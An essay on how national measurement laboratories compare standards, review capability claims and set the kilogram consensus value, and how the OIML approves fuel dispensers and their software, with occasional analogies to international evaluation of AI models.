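A comparison shows how well a laboratory measured one gauge block on one occasion. Customers need other blocks measured, so each laboratory also declares what it can measure routinely. Under BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), each claim names one quantity to be measured, a range and an uncertainty. A laboratory might claim to measure steel gauge blocks from 0.5 to 100 mm with an expanded uncertainty of 40 nanometres.

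A laboratory's claim must describe a service that ordinary customers can get under normal conditions. Some institutes can provide better measurements to a few research clients, but they cannot put the arrangement's logo on the certificates for that work.

Comparison results are the ideal evidence for a laboratory's claim. Reviewers can also consider publications, reports of site visits and work on regional projects, because laboratories offer far more services than anyone could compare directly. Each comparison's protocol should specify which claims the results can support, which metrologists call "how far the light shines". A good result for a 100 mm steel block may support a claim for shorter blocks made of the same steel, but it is little evidence that the laboratory can measure the diameter of a ring.

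The institute also needs a quality system, usually one that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories. The system covers written procedures, records, equipment checks and the correction of errors. Either an accreditation body or the institute's regional peers can review it. Without this requirement, a laboratory could assign its best people to the comparison and do careless work for the rest of the year.

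Experts from the institute's own region review the claim first. Other regions then have three weeks to say whether they want to review it, and normally lose the right if they miss the deadline. If a reviewer asks for changes, the institute revises the claim and the reviewing regions vote on it. One negative vote blocks approval. Only regions vote, so a single state has no formal veto, though its experts may have influence within their region. If the regions cannot agree, a joint committee of the regional organisations and the bureau tries to settle the matter and can ask the CIPM to arbitrate.

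Reviewers who doubt the paperwork can ask to visit the laboratory, normally at the institute's expense. The institute may refuse the visit or object to particular visitors, but a new claim is put on hold until the two sides agree. If the claim is already in the database and the two sides do not agree within a year, it is removed from public view. Nobody can force an inspection, but an institute that keeps refusing one loses recognition for that service.

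After approval, the bureau adds the claim to a free public database, described in BIPM's *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)*. Anyone can look up an institute's claims and the comparison results behind them, including poor results. For example, a Russian engineer can see how far NIST's measurement was from the reference value without American permission.

Laboratories that cannot join the top-level comparison can take part in a regional one. At least two laboratories should take part in both, so that their results link the two. If a linking laboratory was 5 nanometres above the top-level reference value, and a regional participant measures 10 nanometres above that laboratory, the participant's deviation from the reference value is about 15 nanometres, with some added uncertainty from the link. This deviation has the same official status as one from the top-level comparison.

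### When a result does not fit the claim

Suppose laboratory S had already published a claim that it could measure with an uncertainty of 40 nanometres. Its result missed the reference value by 105 nanometres, more than the uncertainty of that deviation can explain. S can increase the uncertainty in its claim, withdraw the claim temporarily, delete it, or show within six months that it has found and fixed the cause.

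If the pilot or another participant notices the mismatch, the pilot writes to S and copies in S's regional organisation. The organisation has ninety days to send an action plan. If the plan hasn't solved the problem within six months of its discovery, the organisation must ask for the claim to be "greyed out", which hides it from the public database. If S doesn't then produce evidence within five years that it has solved the problem, the claim is deleted.

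An institute that increases its stated uncertainty needs only its region's confirmation, while one that wants to reduce it must go through the full review again. If an institute thinks its comparison result does not reflect its usual performance, it can ask for a new comparison with the pilot laboratory or another participant, but the old result stays in the published report.

Nobody fines S or expels it, and its other claims remain valid. In length metrology, the pilot laboratory often writes a short report listing the outliers and the planned remedies, but only the participants and the specialist committee see it. A customer who finds no entry for a service may therefore not know whether S withdrew it last month or never offered it, unless the customer reads the comparison reports.

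There is some evidence that comparisons lead laboratories to improve. A 2013 European pilot study tested instruments that measure the electric charge on tiny airborne particles. Some laboratories were further from the reference values than their stated uncertainties allowed. Participants reviewed their uncertainty budgets and identified possible errors, including some in the air flow through the instruments. Salzenstein and colleagues report that in the key comparisons of 2017 and 2024 many institutes measured more accurately and stated more realistic uncertainties. Better instruments may explain part of the improvement.

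### Growth and workload

BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* counts 258 institutes: 98 national metrology institutes, four international organizations and 156 designated institutes, which are laboratories that a state has made responsible for particular quantities. By August 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 published capabilities. The bureau has published more capabilities since, including two for Uzbekistan in time and frequency in November 2026 (BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*).

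The number of capabilities is a poor measure of how much the system covers, because an institute can split one service into many entries or combine many into a table. Participation is still clearly uneven, since in March 2015 about 45% of the entries came from Europe's regional organisation and 2% from Africa's.

The directors who signed in 1999 expected several busy years while the first comparisons and reviews went through but, according to Henson, did not expect the work to continue at that level. New countries joined, chemistry brought in thousands of claims, and old comparisons needed repeating. A few leading institutes did most of the work, organising comparisons and reviewing other laboratories' claims as well as preparing their own.

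In 2015 the directors and other users of the system set up a review at a workshop. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) gives the conclusions of the review group, which included senior staff of the American, Chinese and Russian institutes. The group called the arrangement a great success but wanted the total effort it required to stop rising and, where possible, to fall. Under its nine recommendations, committees would plan comparisons years ahead, draw wider conclusions from each one and share the work of running them. Reviewers would spend less time on low-risk claims and might skip the second, interregional review where they could justify it. Institutes would stop treating the number of their published claims as a sign of success.

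The chemistry committee kept its interregional reviews because it found that some regions still lacked the necessary experts. A system can save work by trusting each region's own review, but only if every region has enough people who can spot a bad claim.

The bureau published revised rules in January 2021, but the reviews remain a burden. The chemists received 311 new or revised claims for their 2026 cycle (BIPM), and the 2026 agenda of the thermometry committee's group on capability claims lists "difficulties and delays" over the previous two years (BIPM). Physical standards change slowly enough for a system like this to work, but the results of a three-year comparison of AI evaluators would be about models that few people still used.

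### Evidence of savings

The arrangement's savings are hard to estimate, but Henson gives three cases from KRISS, South Korea's national institute. In the largest, a Korean manufacturer was building two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia, with about 10,000 measuring instruments subject to Russian state control. The contract required traceability to Russian national standards. Because both countries took part in the arrangement, Russia's institute for legal metrology accepted calibration in Korea, which saved $16 million. A similar project for an oil company operating in the United States saved $11 million. In the third case, a Mexican maker of car parts whose measurements were traceable to KRISS saved $5 million when it supplied a client in India.

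The savings are plausible, since sending thousands of instruments abroad is expensive. But the figures come from an institute with an interest in showing that the arrangement is useful, and Henson does not explain how KRISS calculated them. Korea might also have made some of these savings through bilateral agreements. Three successful cases cannot show the total benefit to trade, or whether it exceeds the cost of all the comparisons and reviews.

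Better evidence that the system is useful comes from its users. In 2013 the international association of accreditation bodies named the database in its policy on traceability. By 2015 about 49,000 accredited laboratories worked under that policy, so the arrangement affects many measurements by firms that have never heard of it.

### What the signatories recognise

The arrangement has two parts. In the first, the institutes recognise the degrees of equivalence established by the comparisons. In the second, they recognise each other's calibration and measurement certificates, but only for the quantities, ranges and uncertainties in the database. An institute can join only the first part. Each laboratory remains responsible for its own measurements, and neither the bureau nor the other signatories guarantee them.

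A Korean certificate for a pressure gauge on one of the oil platforms might state that the gauge read 0.02 bar too high at 50 bar, with an uncertainty of 0.01 bar. If the Korean institute's published claim covers that measurement, the Russian institute recognises the certificate as valid. This does not mean it accepts that the gauge is well designed, that it will stay accurate at sea or that the platform is safe. The OIML's certificates separately address the approval of regulated instruments.

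The arrangement also doesn't oblige a Russian or American regulator to accept the certificate. When the General Conference endorsed the arrangement in 1999, it only invited member states to encourage their other authorities to accept such certificates. A regulator can still refuse a foreign certificate and make the exporter repeat the calibration, as it could in the 1980s, though it now has less reason to.

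Under a similar arrangement for AI, one government's institute could accept another's finding that a model solved 62% of a set of cyberattack tasks, within a stated uncertainty and under an agreed protocol. The governments could still disagree about whether a model with that score is dangerous, so one could ban it while the other allowed its release.

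## How laboratories in rival states compare the kilogram

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype, which the BIPM kept in a vault outside Paris. Because the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, chipping it would have increased the mass of every other object as expressed in kilograms.

Between 1988 and 1992 the bureau compared the prototype with its six official copies and with the kilograms of member states. Many copies had gained mass relative to the prototype, and the spread suggested a drift of about 30 to 50 micrograms in a century. (A microgram is a billionth of a kilogram, and a grain of table salt weighs about 60.) A balance measures only the difference between two objects, so more weighing could not settle whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost some. CGPM's *Monitoring the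 stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1995) acknowledges the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" and asks national laboratories to develop independent methods.

The bureau had a similar problem with its working standards, which it used for everyday calibrations to spare the prototype. In 2014 it took the prototype out for the first time in 22 years and washed 17 µg of dirt off it. The official copies had changed by only 1 µg on average relative to the prototype, so the earlier trend had not continued. But the working standards had each lost between 18 and 88 µg. The ones used most had lost the most, which pointed to wear. Without the prototype, the staff could compare the working standards only with each other, so they had noticed them drifting apart but not that all of them were getting lighter. As a result, the mass unit that the bureau passed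 on to other countries was wrong by 35 µg. If national AI institutes checked their evaluations only against each other's, the evaluations could drift together in the same way.

The error spread to other laboratories' work. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (Schlamminger, Steiner and colleagues, 2015) had to correct a result that NIST had already published. The bureau now uses six of its twelve working standards for routine work, three once a year and three only every five years, so that comparisons between the groups reveal wear.

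### Two ways to make a kilogram

The 2019 definition replaced the cylinder with a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The value is exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and a joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. The metre and the second were already defined, so fixing the constant leaves only one possible size for the kilogram. Physicists used to measure the constant with a known kilogram, and they now run the same experiments in reverse to measure a mass from the constant.

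One of these experiments is the Kibble balance, formerly called the watt balance, which works in two steps. First, the operators put a mass *m* on a balance from which a coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field. They send a current *I* through the coil and adjust it until the magnetic force equals the weight. That force is *BLI*, where *B* is the strength of the field and *L* the length of the wire. Nobody can measure *BL* accurately enough, so in the second step the operators move the coil through the same field at a speed *v* and measure the voltage *U* that this produces. *BL* then cancels out:

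$$mg = BLI, \qquad U = BLv \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad m = \frac{UI}{gv}$$

A laser measures the speed, and a separate instrument measures the local gravity *g*. The Planck constant *h* enters through the electrical measurements. One quantum device produces voltages of *nhf*/2*e* and another a resistance of *h*/*ie*², where *f* is a frequency, *e* the charge of the electron, and *n* and *i* whole numbers. The current is a voltage divided by a resistance, so *UI* contains two voltages and one resistance, and *e* cancels too:

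$$m = \frac{i\,n_1 n_2 f_1 f_2}{4gv}\,h$$

China's NIM uses a variant of the Kibble balance called the joule balance, which measures the change in magnetic flux between two positions rather than the voltage at a given speed.

The other method counts atoms. It uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28, about 94 mm across and about one kilogram in mass. Silicon atoms form a regular crystal with eight atoms in every small cube of side *a*. Scientists measure *a* with X-rays and the sphere's volume *V* with lasers, which gives 8*V*/*a*³ atoms, or about 2 × 10²⁵. They multiply this by the mass of one atom, which physicists know accurately in terms of the Planck constant. They then correct for defects in the crystal and add the mass of the thin layers of oxide and water on its surface.

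The Kibble balance and the atom count are vulnerable to different errors, such as a badly aligned coil in the first and a wrong crystal spacing in the second, so a shared error is unlikely if their results agree. Before the kilogram was redefined, the CIPM's committee for mass wanted consistent results from at least three independent experiments that included both methods. According to *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014), each experiment needed a standard uncertainty no larger than 50 µg in a kilogram, and at least one had to reach 20 µg.

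Physicists who know the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once they get it. *Determination of the Planck constant using a watt balance* (2014) describes how a NIST team guarded against this by measuring the constant in 2012 and 2013 without knowing the exact mass of the weight it used. The team learned the mass during a public talk. The same apparatus had given lower values until 2010, when the results shifted by the equivalent of 90 µg in a kilogram, and nobody found a satisfactory explanation. The team added an extra uncertainty to cover the disagreement among NIST's results, but its final value was still about two of its standard uncertainties below the one later chosen to define the kilogram. Working blind kept the team from steering towards an expected answer, but it could not remove faults in the apparatus.

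### The disagreement of 2017

By 2017 physicists had eight results precise enough to help fix the Planck constant, but the results were statistically inconsistent. The largest differences were about four times the standard uncertainty of the difference, which chance alone would produce about once in 16,000 comparisons. *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2020) reports one such difference between NIST's newer Kibble balance and the international project that made the silicon spheres. Kilograms produced using these experiments would have differed by up to 70 µg, according to *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022).

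The scientists who chose the constant multiplied all the stated uncertainties by 1.7 and calculated a best value from the results. That was enough to fix the constant, but the experiments still disagreed. A laboratory that switched to its own Kibble balance or sphere might have issued certificates that contradicted another country's.

The committee for mass went ahead with the new definition but asked every laboratory to use a common "consensus value" until the experiments agreed. This value is the mass of the old prototype, based on an average of comparisons. Every national laboratory had weights traceable to the prototype, so each could apply the value with a small subtraction, without sending anything to Paris.

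The first consensus value took effect in February 2021 and put the prototype at 1 kg − 2 µg. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2020) shows that this was the plain average of three figures: zero from the 2014 calibration against the prototype, +12.4 µg from a trial comparison in 2016 and −18.8 µg from the first official comparison in 2019. The average had a calculated standard uncertainty of 6 µg, but the committee had already decided to use 20 µg, which was typical of a well-developed experiment.

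The wider figure better described what metrologists knew. The average was only −2 µg, but the experiments' mean had fallen by 31 µg between 2016 and 2019. NIST's result had dropped by 60 µg for unknown reasons. The result from PTB, Germany's national institute, had dropped by 46 µg, mainly because of a new crystal, a new value for the atomic spacing and a new way of analysing the surface. Few customers would have noticed the extra uncertainty, because the national laboratories' published uncertainties for a kilogram already ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg in 2015, according to CIPM. Only the most accurate laboratories had to increase theirs.

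### The comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024

Any national laboratory with a working experiment could take part in the three comparisons if its standard uncertainty was below 200 µg and it could keep to the timetable. It also needed a peer-reviewed article with a detailed uncertainty budget and some evidence that its results were repeatable. From 2021 the published uncertainty had to be close to the one the laboratory claimed in the comparison, which matters because a laboratory that understates its uncertainty gains influence over the reference value.

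The gauge block in the earlier example travelled from laboratory to laboratory. The kilogram comparisons instead used a star design. Each laboratory measured one or two of its own weights with its own experiment and sent them to the bureau, which then weighed them all against each other. Damage in transit could spoil only one laboratory's entry, and no laboratory had to wait for another to finish. The bureau's reference weight had to be stable, but the bureau did not need to know its exact mass, because an error in that value would have shifted every result by the same amount.

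The weighing machine held six weights in a vacuum and compared all fifteen pairs. On 5 and 6 March 2025 it held two American kilograms, two Chinese kilograms and two of the bureau's own. The bureau measured 468 differences in mass for the 2024 comparison. Weighing in a vacuum typically added an uncertainty of only about 1.5 µg. Each laboratory checked its weights again after their return to see whether they had changed. Covid restrictions prevented this check for the Korean, Chinese and Japanese weights in the first round, so the organisers assumed that these had been as stable as the others.

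Seven laboratories took part in 2019: the bureau and the national institutes of South Korea, China, the United States, Japan, Canada and Germany. In 2021 South Korea dropped out, and France, Switzerland and Türkiye joined. Taiwan's laboratory, which participates under the name Chinese Taipei, joined in 2024, bringing the total to ten. The table shows how far six of the participants deviated from the bureau's mass unit, in micrograms, with standard uncertainties.

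| Laboratory | Method | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | −3.4 ± 11.8 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | +9.5 ± 11.8 |
| PTB (Germany) | Silicon sphere | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |
| NIST (United States) | Kibble balance | −18.5 ± 27.0 | −15.8 ± 26.6 | −15.0 ± 13.5 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | Silicon sphere | −16.6 ± 21.4 | −8.6 ± 23.4 | −21.5 ± 21.0 |
| NIM (China) | Joule balance | −30.5 ± 45.6 | +2.0 ± 40.6 | −32.2 ± 29.3 |
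| BIPM | Kibble balance | +6.4 ± 49.1 | −39.1 ± 41.2 | −17.8 ± 36.1 |
| Reference value | Weighted mean | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |

The worst disagreement was between two allies. In 2021 the Canadian and German results were 50.1 µg apart. Doubling their standard uncertainties and combining them gives 36.2 µg, so the agreement ratio was about 1.4. It had been about 1.05 in 2019, when the gap was 36.5 µg, and it fell to about 0.8 in 2024, when the gap was 28 µg. (These ratios ignore any correlation between the two results.)

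The United States and China agreed more easily. In 2024 their laboratories, NIST and NIM, were 17 µg apart, and the ratio of that difference to their combined expanded uncertainty of about 65 µg was about 0.3. Much of that margin comes from China's larger uncertainty. The ratio was about 0.1 in 2019 and 0.2 in 2021, so it rose as both laboratories reduced their uncertainties.

All the results in the 2021 round passed a standard consistency test, even though the two most precise, from Canada and Germany, disagreed. This was possible because the other laboratories' results had larger uncertainties. The Canadian and German results carried 71% of the weight in the reference value, which fell between them and outside the 95% range of both. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2023) called this "problematic" in *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations* and traced the same gap back to 2017.

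PTB later found that part of the cause was its software for analysing X-ray measurements of the spheres' surfaces, which had underestimated the oxygen there. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the surface layers, roughly half of the change in PTB's result between 2021 and 2024. PTB concluded that the same error had affected its earlier results. Taiwan's laboratory calibrates its surface analysis with samples from PTB and relies on PTB for other properties of its sphere, so a comparison between only those two laboratories might have missed the error. The Canadian balance does not depend on any of this. An AI institute that borrowed another's tasks and grading software could likewise confirm the other's score without testing it independently.

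### Withdrawn weights and an excluded result

China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM) sent two weights in 2024, and their results differed by 195 µg. NIM rechecked its measurements and found nothing wrong. The organisers suspected that the steel weight had changed after NIM measured it, but they could not show how. They and NIM agreed to leave it out (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026, *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*). In 2021 the organisers had discarded one Swiss and one Chinese weight, also without finding a definite cause.

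These decisions are reasonable if everyone assumes good faith. A suspicious government could object that China had two attempts and kept the one closer to everyone else's. The best safeguard was that the published report includes the discarded figure, so anyone can see how far off it was. Rivals would probably want the rule for dropping a result fixed in advance, like the statistical method.

Taiwan's result was 4 µg above the bureau's mass unit and agreed well with the others. The organisers published it but left it out of the reference value, because Chinese Taipei is an associate of the General Conference rather than a member state. Including it would have moved the reference value by only about 0.4 µg, because its uncertainty was large. Publishing the result separately let Taiwan's laboratory show how well it measured without settling Taiwan's disputed political status.

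### How the committee set the 2026 value

The committee recalculates the consensus value after each comparison from the three most recent figures. In 2023 it replaced the 2014 figure with the 2021 one, and the average became −7 µg. BIPM (2023) told laboratories to reduce their mass values by another 5 µg. The 2026 calculation then dropped the 2016 trial:

$$\frac{-18.8 - 15.2 - 10.7}{3} = -14.9 \ \text{µg}$$

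This would have changed the consensus value by 7.9 µg. The committee's rules let it limit any change to 5 µg, so that the value doesn't shift abruptly when one laboratory rebuilds its experiment or a different group takes part. After a review, the committee applied the limit, and the consensus value since 1 March 2026 has been 1 kg − 12 µg, again with an uncertainty of 20 µg (Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*).

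Because the consensus value is an average that includes older results, it can move in the opposite direction from new ones. The reference value rose towards zero from one comparison to the next, from −18.8 to −15.2 to −10.7 µg, while the consensus value fell from −2 to −7 to −12 µg as older, higher figures dropped out of the average. This did little harm, since the changes were small compared with the uncertainty and the 2026 consensus value is within 1.3 µg of the latest comparison.

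Slow revision suits the kilogram because the quantity barely changes, so a sudden jump in its measured value probably comes from the experiments. A jump in an AI model's score may instead mean somebody has found a better way to bring out its abilities. If an institute averaged the new score with two old ones, or limited how far the official figure could rise, it would then understate what the model can do.

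The committee plans to retire the consensus value eventually and let laboratories rely on their own experiments. It first wants at least five consistent experiments that together cover both methods, each with a standard uncertainty of 40 µg or less and good results in two consecutive comparisons. At least three must have an uncertainty of 20 µg or less. In 2024 only the Canadian, American and German experiments were that precise. Canada's result was just outside its 95% range around the reference value, and Germany's had been well outside in 2021. The committee has also lengthened the interval between comparisons from two years to three, so the consensus value will probably remain in use for some time.

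### Why good faith was easier

The comparisons relied on a good deal of trust. The bureau weighed the objects, but it did not inspect the Kibble balances or check how each laboratory arrived at its figure. In the 2021 round, Canada measured its weights after they returned from Paris. Rivals would want proof that the bureau had kept its own readings secret until such measurements were finished.

As with the metre in 1875, laboratories would have gained little by cheating. A laboratory might claim a smaller uncertainty than it had achieved out of national pride, but others could expose this without access to its building by measuring the same constant of nature.

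The participants also had few secrets to protect. They published their experimental designs and uncertainty budgets, and the weights they sent to Paris were ordinary pieces of metal. By contrast, an unreleased AI model sent abroad for testing would itself be a secret that its developer wants to protect.

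## The OIML and the legal control of measuring instruments

Unlike a national laboratory, a petrol station can profit from an inaccurate measurement. If its pumps show 20 litres whenever they deliver 19.6, a station that sells three million litres a year by its own displays would charge for 60,000 litres that nobody received. Few drivers would notice, because a fuel gauge is too crude to show a shortfall of 0.4 litres. Legal metrology deals with measurements like this one, where one party to a sale owns the instrument and the other has to trust its reading. An AI company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position to the petrol station, since a low score may let it release the model sooner.

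The Metre Convention gave its bureau the job of comparing standards but no role in checking the instruments used in shops. According to the OIML Bulletin (2025), a 1933 proposal for a committee on applied metrology fell outside the convention's scope. A conference in Paris set up a provisional committee in 1937, the war interrupted its work, and governments signed a separate treaty in 1955. Keeping the two treaties separate was practical because trade inspectors, rather than physicists, do most of the checks on scales and pumps. The inspectors rely on national commercial and criminal law, which few governments would have let a scientific committee rewrite.

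### The 1955 convention

OIML's *Convention establishing an International Organisation of Legal Metrology* (1955) created a Conference of government delegates, a Committee and a Bureau, much like the three bodies of the Metre Convention. But governments appoint the Committee's members, who must be serving officials with duties in legal metrology. The Bureau, in Paris, may not do laboratory work. When the Committee needs experiments, it asks member states' departments to carry them out, so the OIML has no reference standards of its own against which to check those of others.

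The OIML's main products are Recommendations, model regulations that each set out how accurate one kind of instrument must be and how to test it. A Conference decision needs four-fifths of the votes cast, with at least two-thirds of the member states present. Members are then "morally obliged" to carry it out as far as possible. The convention also bars the Conference from discussing a particular state's laws and administration unless that state asks, so the Conference cannot take up a complaint that some country never inspects its petrol stations.

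Governments have other reasons to adopt the Recommendations. Writing technical rules for dozens of instruments is expensive, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that writes its own rules for scales may have to justify them to its trading partners.

Rival states joined the OIML early. The Soviet Union, West Germany, India and Iran were among the 24 states that signed its convention in 1955, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention Establishing an International Organisation of Legal Metrology*). Israel joined in 1966, the United States in 1972, North Korea in 1974, South Korea in 1978 and China in 1985. By late 2025 there were 64 member states and 67 corresponding members, which can send observers but not vote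 (Mathew, 2026, *Report by the CIML President*). China and the United States are both active in the organization. A Chinese vice-minister joined the council that advises the OIML's president in June 2026, according to the OIML, and an American office at NIST led the committee that wrote the Recommendation on fuel dispensers (Richter, 2015).

### A fuel dispenser from type approval to the forecourt

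That Recommendation, R 117, covers systems that measure flowing liquids other than water, from oil pipelines to milk tankers. The edition by OIML (2019) allows a petrol dispenser to be wrong by at most 0.5% in either direction, which is a quarter of a litre on a 50-litre delivery. The meter inside the dispenser has a tighter limit of 0.3% when a laboratory tests it separately, which leaves room for errors from the pump, the hose and the rest of the system. Pipeline systems must stay within 0.3%, while dispensers of liquefied petroleum gas may be off by up to 1%.

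A percentage alone would be too strict for small sales, because a little fuel left in the hose matters more when the customer buys two litres than fifty. R 117 therefore also sets a minimum allowance, which depends on the smallest quantity the dispenser is meant to measure. If that is 2 litres, the allowance is

$$E_{\min} = 2 \times 2\ \text{L} \times 0.5\% = 0.02\ \text{L}$$

The larger of the two limits applies, so at 2 litres the dispenser may be wrong by up to 20 millilitres, or 1%. From 4 litres upwards, the limit is the ordinary 0.5%.

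A maximum permissible error, unlike a laboratory's stated uncertainty, is a limit that regulators set in advance, and an instrument that exceeds it is illegal to use. The limit is partly a political choice because regulators have to weigh the customer's loss against the cost of better dispensers.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model of fuel dispenser, the model needs type approval. A laboratory tests one or more samples across the range of conditions they are designed for, including temperature, pressure and flow rate. The fastest permitted flow must be at least ten times the slowest, because a meter that is accurate at full flow may be inaccurate when the customer slowly adds the last half litre. The laboratory also checks that the dispenser removes air from the fuel, so that customers don't pay for air. For thin liquids such as petrol, air must not change the measurement by more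 than 0.5%.

Technicians may not adjust the sample between tests. But if the dispenser has an adjustment device, its errors at different flow rates need only lie within a band 1% wide. A dispenser whose errors range from +0.2% to +1.0% can pass, because a technician can later shift them all down to between −0.4% and +0.4%. If the samples pass, the national authority approves the type and issues a certificate that describes it.

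Type approval does not show that any particular dispenser is accurate, so an inspector or an authorised firm checks each one before its first legal use. A common method is to pump fuel into a metal can with a calibration traceable to the national standards. Suppose the display shows 20.00 litres and the can contains 19.88. The display is 0.12 litres (0.6%) too high, so the dispenser fails until someone adjusts it. If it passes, the inspector marks it and seals the parts that could change its accuracy. A traditional seal is a wire through the cover of the adjustment screw, closed with a stamped piece of lead or plastic. The seal does not prevent tampering, but if someone breaks it to reach the screw, the next inspector can see that.

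Inspectors recheck instruments because parts wear. National law sets the interval, which is two years for German fuel dispensers. R 117 applies the same 0.5% error limit at these later checks as at the first one, but the OIML allows shop scales twice as much error in use as when they are new.

Between these visits, officials can make unannounced checks and compare dispensers in use with the approved type. This market surveillance is the part of legal metrology most like policing. Under national law, an inspector can close a faulty dispenser, and a court can fine or imprison an owner who tampered with it.

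An owner can still exploit the limits without breaking any seal. If a licensed technician sets every dispenser to deliver 0.4% less than it shows, they all pass, and a station that sells three million litres a year charges for 12,000 litres it didn't deliver. For several kinds of meter, EU rules forbid using the permitted errors to favour one side systematically. Inspectors can look for this by checking whether a station's errors are all in the same direction, since unintentional errors should fall on both sides of zero.

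### Certificates for use abroad

A manufacturer that sells the same dispenser in ten countries could face ten rounds of type approval. Kochsiek and Odin, in *Measures to be taken for a worldwide recognition of certificates in metrology*, described the repeated tests of the 1990s as a considerable cost to suppliers and a waste for their countries. The OIML had started a voluntary certificate system in 1991, which had produced about 600 certificates by the time they wrote. A stricter arrangement followed in 2005, and the present certification system replaced both in January 2018.

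A manufacturer from any country can apply to any of the system's issuing authorities, which are certification bodies in member states. The authority has a laboratory test samples of the instrument against the relevant Recommendation. It then issues a certificate with a detailed evaluation report, and the Bureau in Paris publishes the certificate. The manufacturer takes both documents to the regulator in the country where it wants to sell, and the regulator can use them to grant its own approval without repeating the tests. The certificate covers the instrument's design, unlike the calibration certificates under the 1999 arrangement.

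The system would fail if an issuing authority could pass poor instruments to win business, so other members control who may issue certificates. OIML (2025) requires authorities to meet the international standard for certification bodies, and laboratories to meet the one for testing and calibration laboratories. For the first two years after a kind of instrument enters the system, they can declare their own compliance, with supporting evidence. After that, they need either accreditation or an on-site peer assessment by approved experts. A review committee studies the reports, and the management committee then votes.

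Approving or suspending an authority requires the support of at least 80% of the voting members. The committee had 24 of them in 2025, so if all voted, five could block a decision. No country has a veto. This threshold seems sensible for a system that includes rivals, since a hostile government would need four others to keep a competent laboratory out. But it also lets a bad laboratory stay in if enough members oppose suspending it.

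A manufacturer's own laboratory can also do some of the testing, under the issuing authority's supervision. The evaluation report must disclose this, and each receiving country decides whether to accept such results. AI developers' own evaluations could be treated the same way, and labeled so that a foreign government can refuse them.

Receiving countries keep a good deal of freedom. A regulator that joins signs a declaration listing the kinds of instrument for which it will accept OIML reports, and OIML's *Information for Utilizers and Associates* describes even this as a commitment "in principle". The regulator can add national requirements that go beyond the Recommendation, as long as it defines how to test for them, and can choose which foreign laboratories it trusts to do those tests. For example, a country with very cold winters might require a test at a lower temperature.

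By 2025 the system had 14 issuing authorities and covered 41 kinds of instrument. It issued 292 certificates in 2024, up from 249 in 2020 (Schmidt (2026), in *OIML-CS report on 2025*). Efficacy News reports a total of 1,978 certificates and 28 laboratories. China's NIM, one of the issuing authorities, added a laboratory in Jiangsu in September 2026 to test electricity meters and conveyor-belt scales. A foreign regulator that uses NIM's certificates relies on Chinese measurements without repeating them.

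The number of members accepting the reports has grown more slowly than the organisers wanted. By 2025, only 38 of the OIML's 131 members and corresponding members had agreed to accept them. Schmidt, who reported on the system for its members, wants to make it easier for regulators to join without committing to all of it. That would bring in more countries, but manufacturers would be less sure how far each country would accept their certificates.

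A more serious gap in the certificates is that nobody in the system formally checks whether the samples represent the instruments the factory will produce, as they should. A manufacturer could send an unusually well-made dispenser to the laboratory and sell worse ones. A working group of the management committee is considering whether to add production checks. For now, each country has to find out for itself whether the dispensers on its forecourts match the one in the certificate.

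### Software that can change after approval

An inspector in 1955 could open a fuel dispenser and see gears. In a modern one, a sensor sends electrical pulses to a computer, which converts them into litres and a price. Changing a few lines of code can now alter the reading, where tampering once took a file and a screwdriver, and the change can be made after the instrument has been approved. The OIML addresses this in D 31, *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), which guides the committees that write Recommendations. These committees decide how much of D 31 to apply to each kind of instrument, and can ask for stronger protection where fraud would be more profitable.

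Under D 31, software that affects the measurement must have an identifier, and any change to the software requires a new one. The approval certificate records the identifier and explains how to display it. An inspector at the petrol station can then press a few buttons and compare the display with the certificate. A version number is enough at the normal level of risk. At the higher level, the instrument can calculate a checksum, a short code computed from the whole program that changes if anyone alters the program.

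The software may not contain hidden or undocumented functions, and it must ignore any command, from the keypad or over a network, that could improperly affect the measurement. Changes to important settings leave a trace, either in a counter that nobody can reset or in a log with the time and the old and new values. If the counter read 14 at the inspector's last visit and reads 15 now, someone has changed a setting, and the dispenser counts as having a broken seal.

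Manufacturers also need to correct faults in instruments that are already in use. D 31 gives them two ways, both of which allow only software versions that conform to the approved type. After a "verified update", the instrument may not return to legal use until someone has checked it again, normally on site. A "traced update" needs no new check, but it must not change existing settings, and the instrument must confirm that the new software came from the certificate's owner and that nobody altered it in transit. The log records every attempt, including failed ones. If the new software fails these tests, the instrument discards it and either keeps the old version or stops measuring.

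D 31 covers instruments that contain a neural network whose parameters change during use. In its example, the instrument calculates a digital fingerprint of all the parameters, logs a new fingerprint whenever they change, and keeps the matching files in case an inspector asks for them. Anyone who relies on a result must also be told that such software helped to produce it. Two governments evaluating an AI model could use the same kind of fingerprint to confirm that they had tested identical copies. But the fingerprint doesn't show what the parameters do. An inspector who learned from the log that a dispenser's network had changed would still need the metal can to check whether the dispenser now gave short measure.

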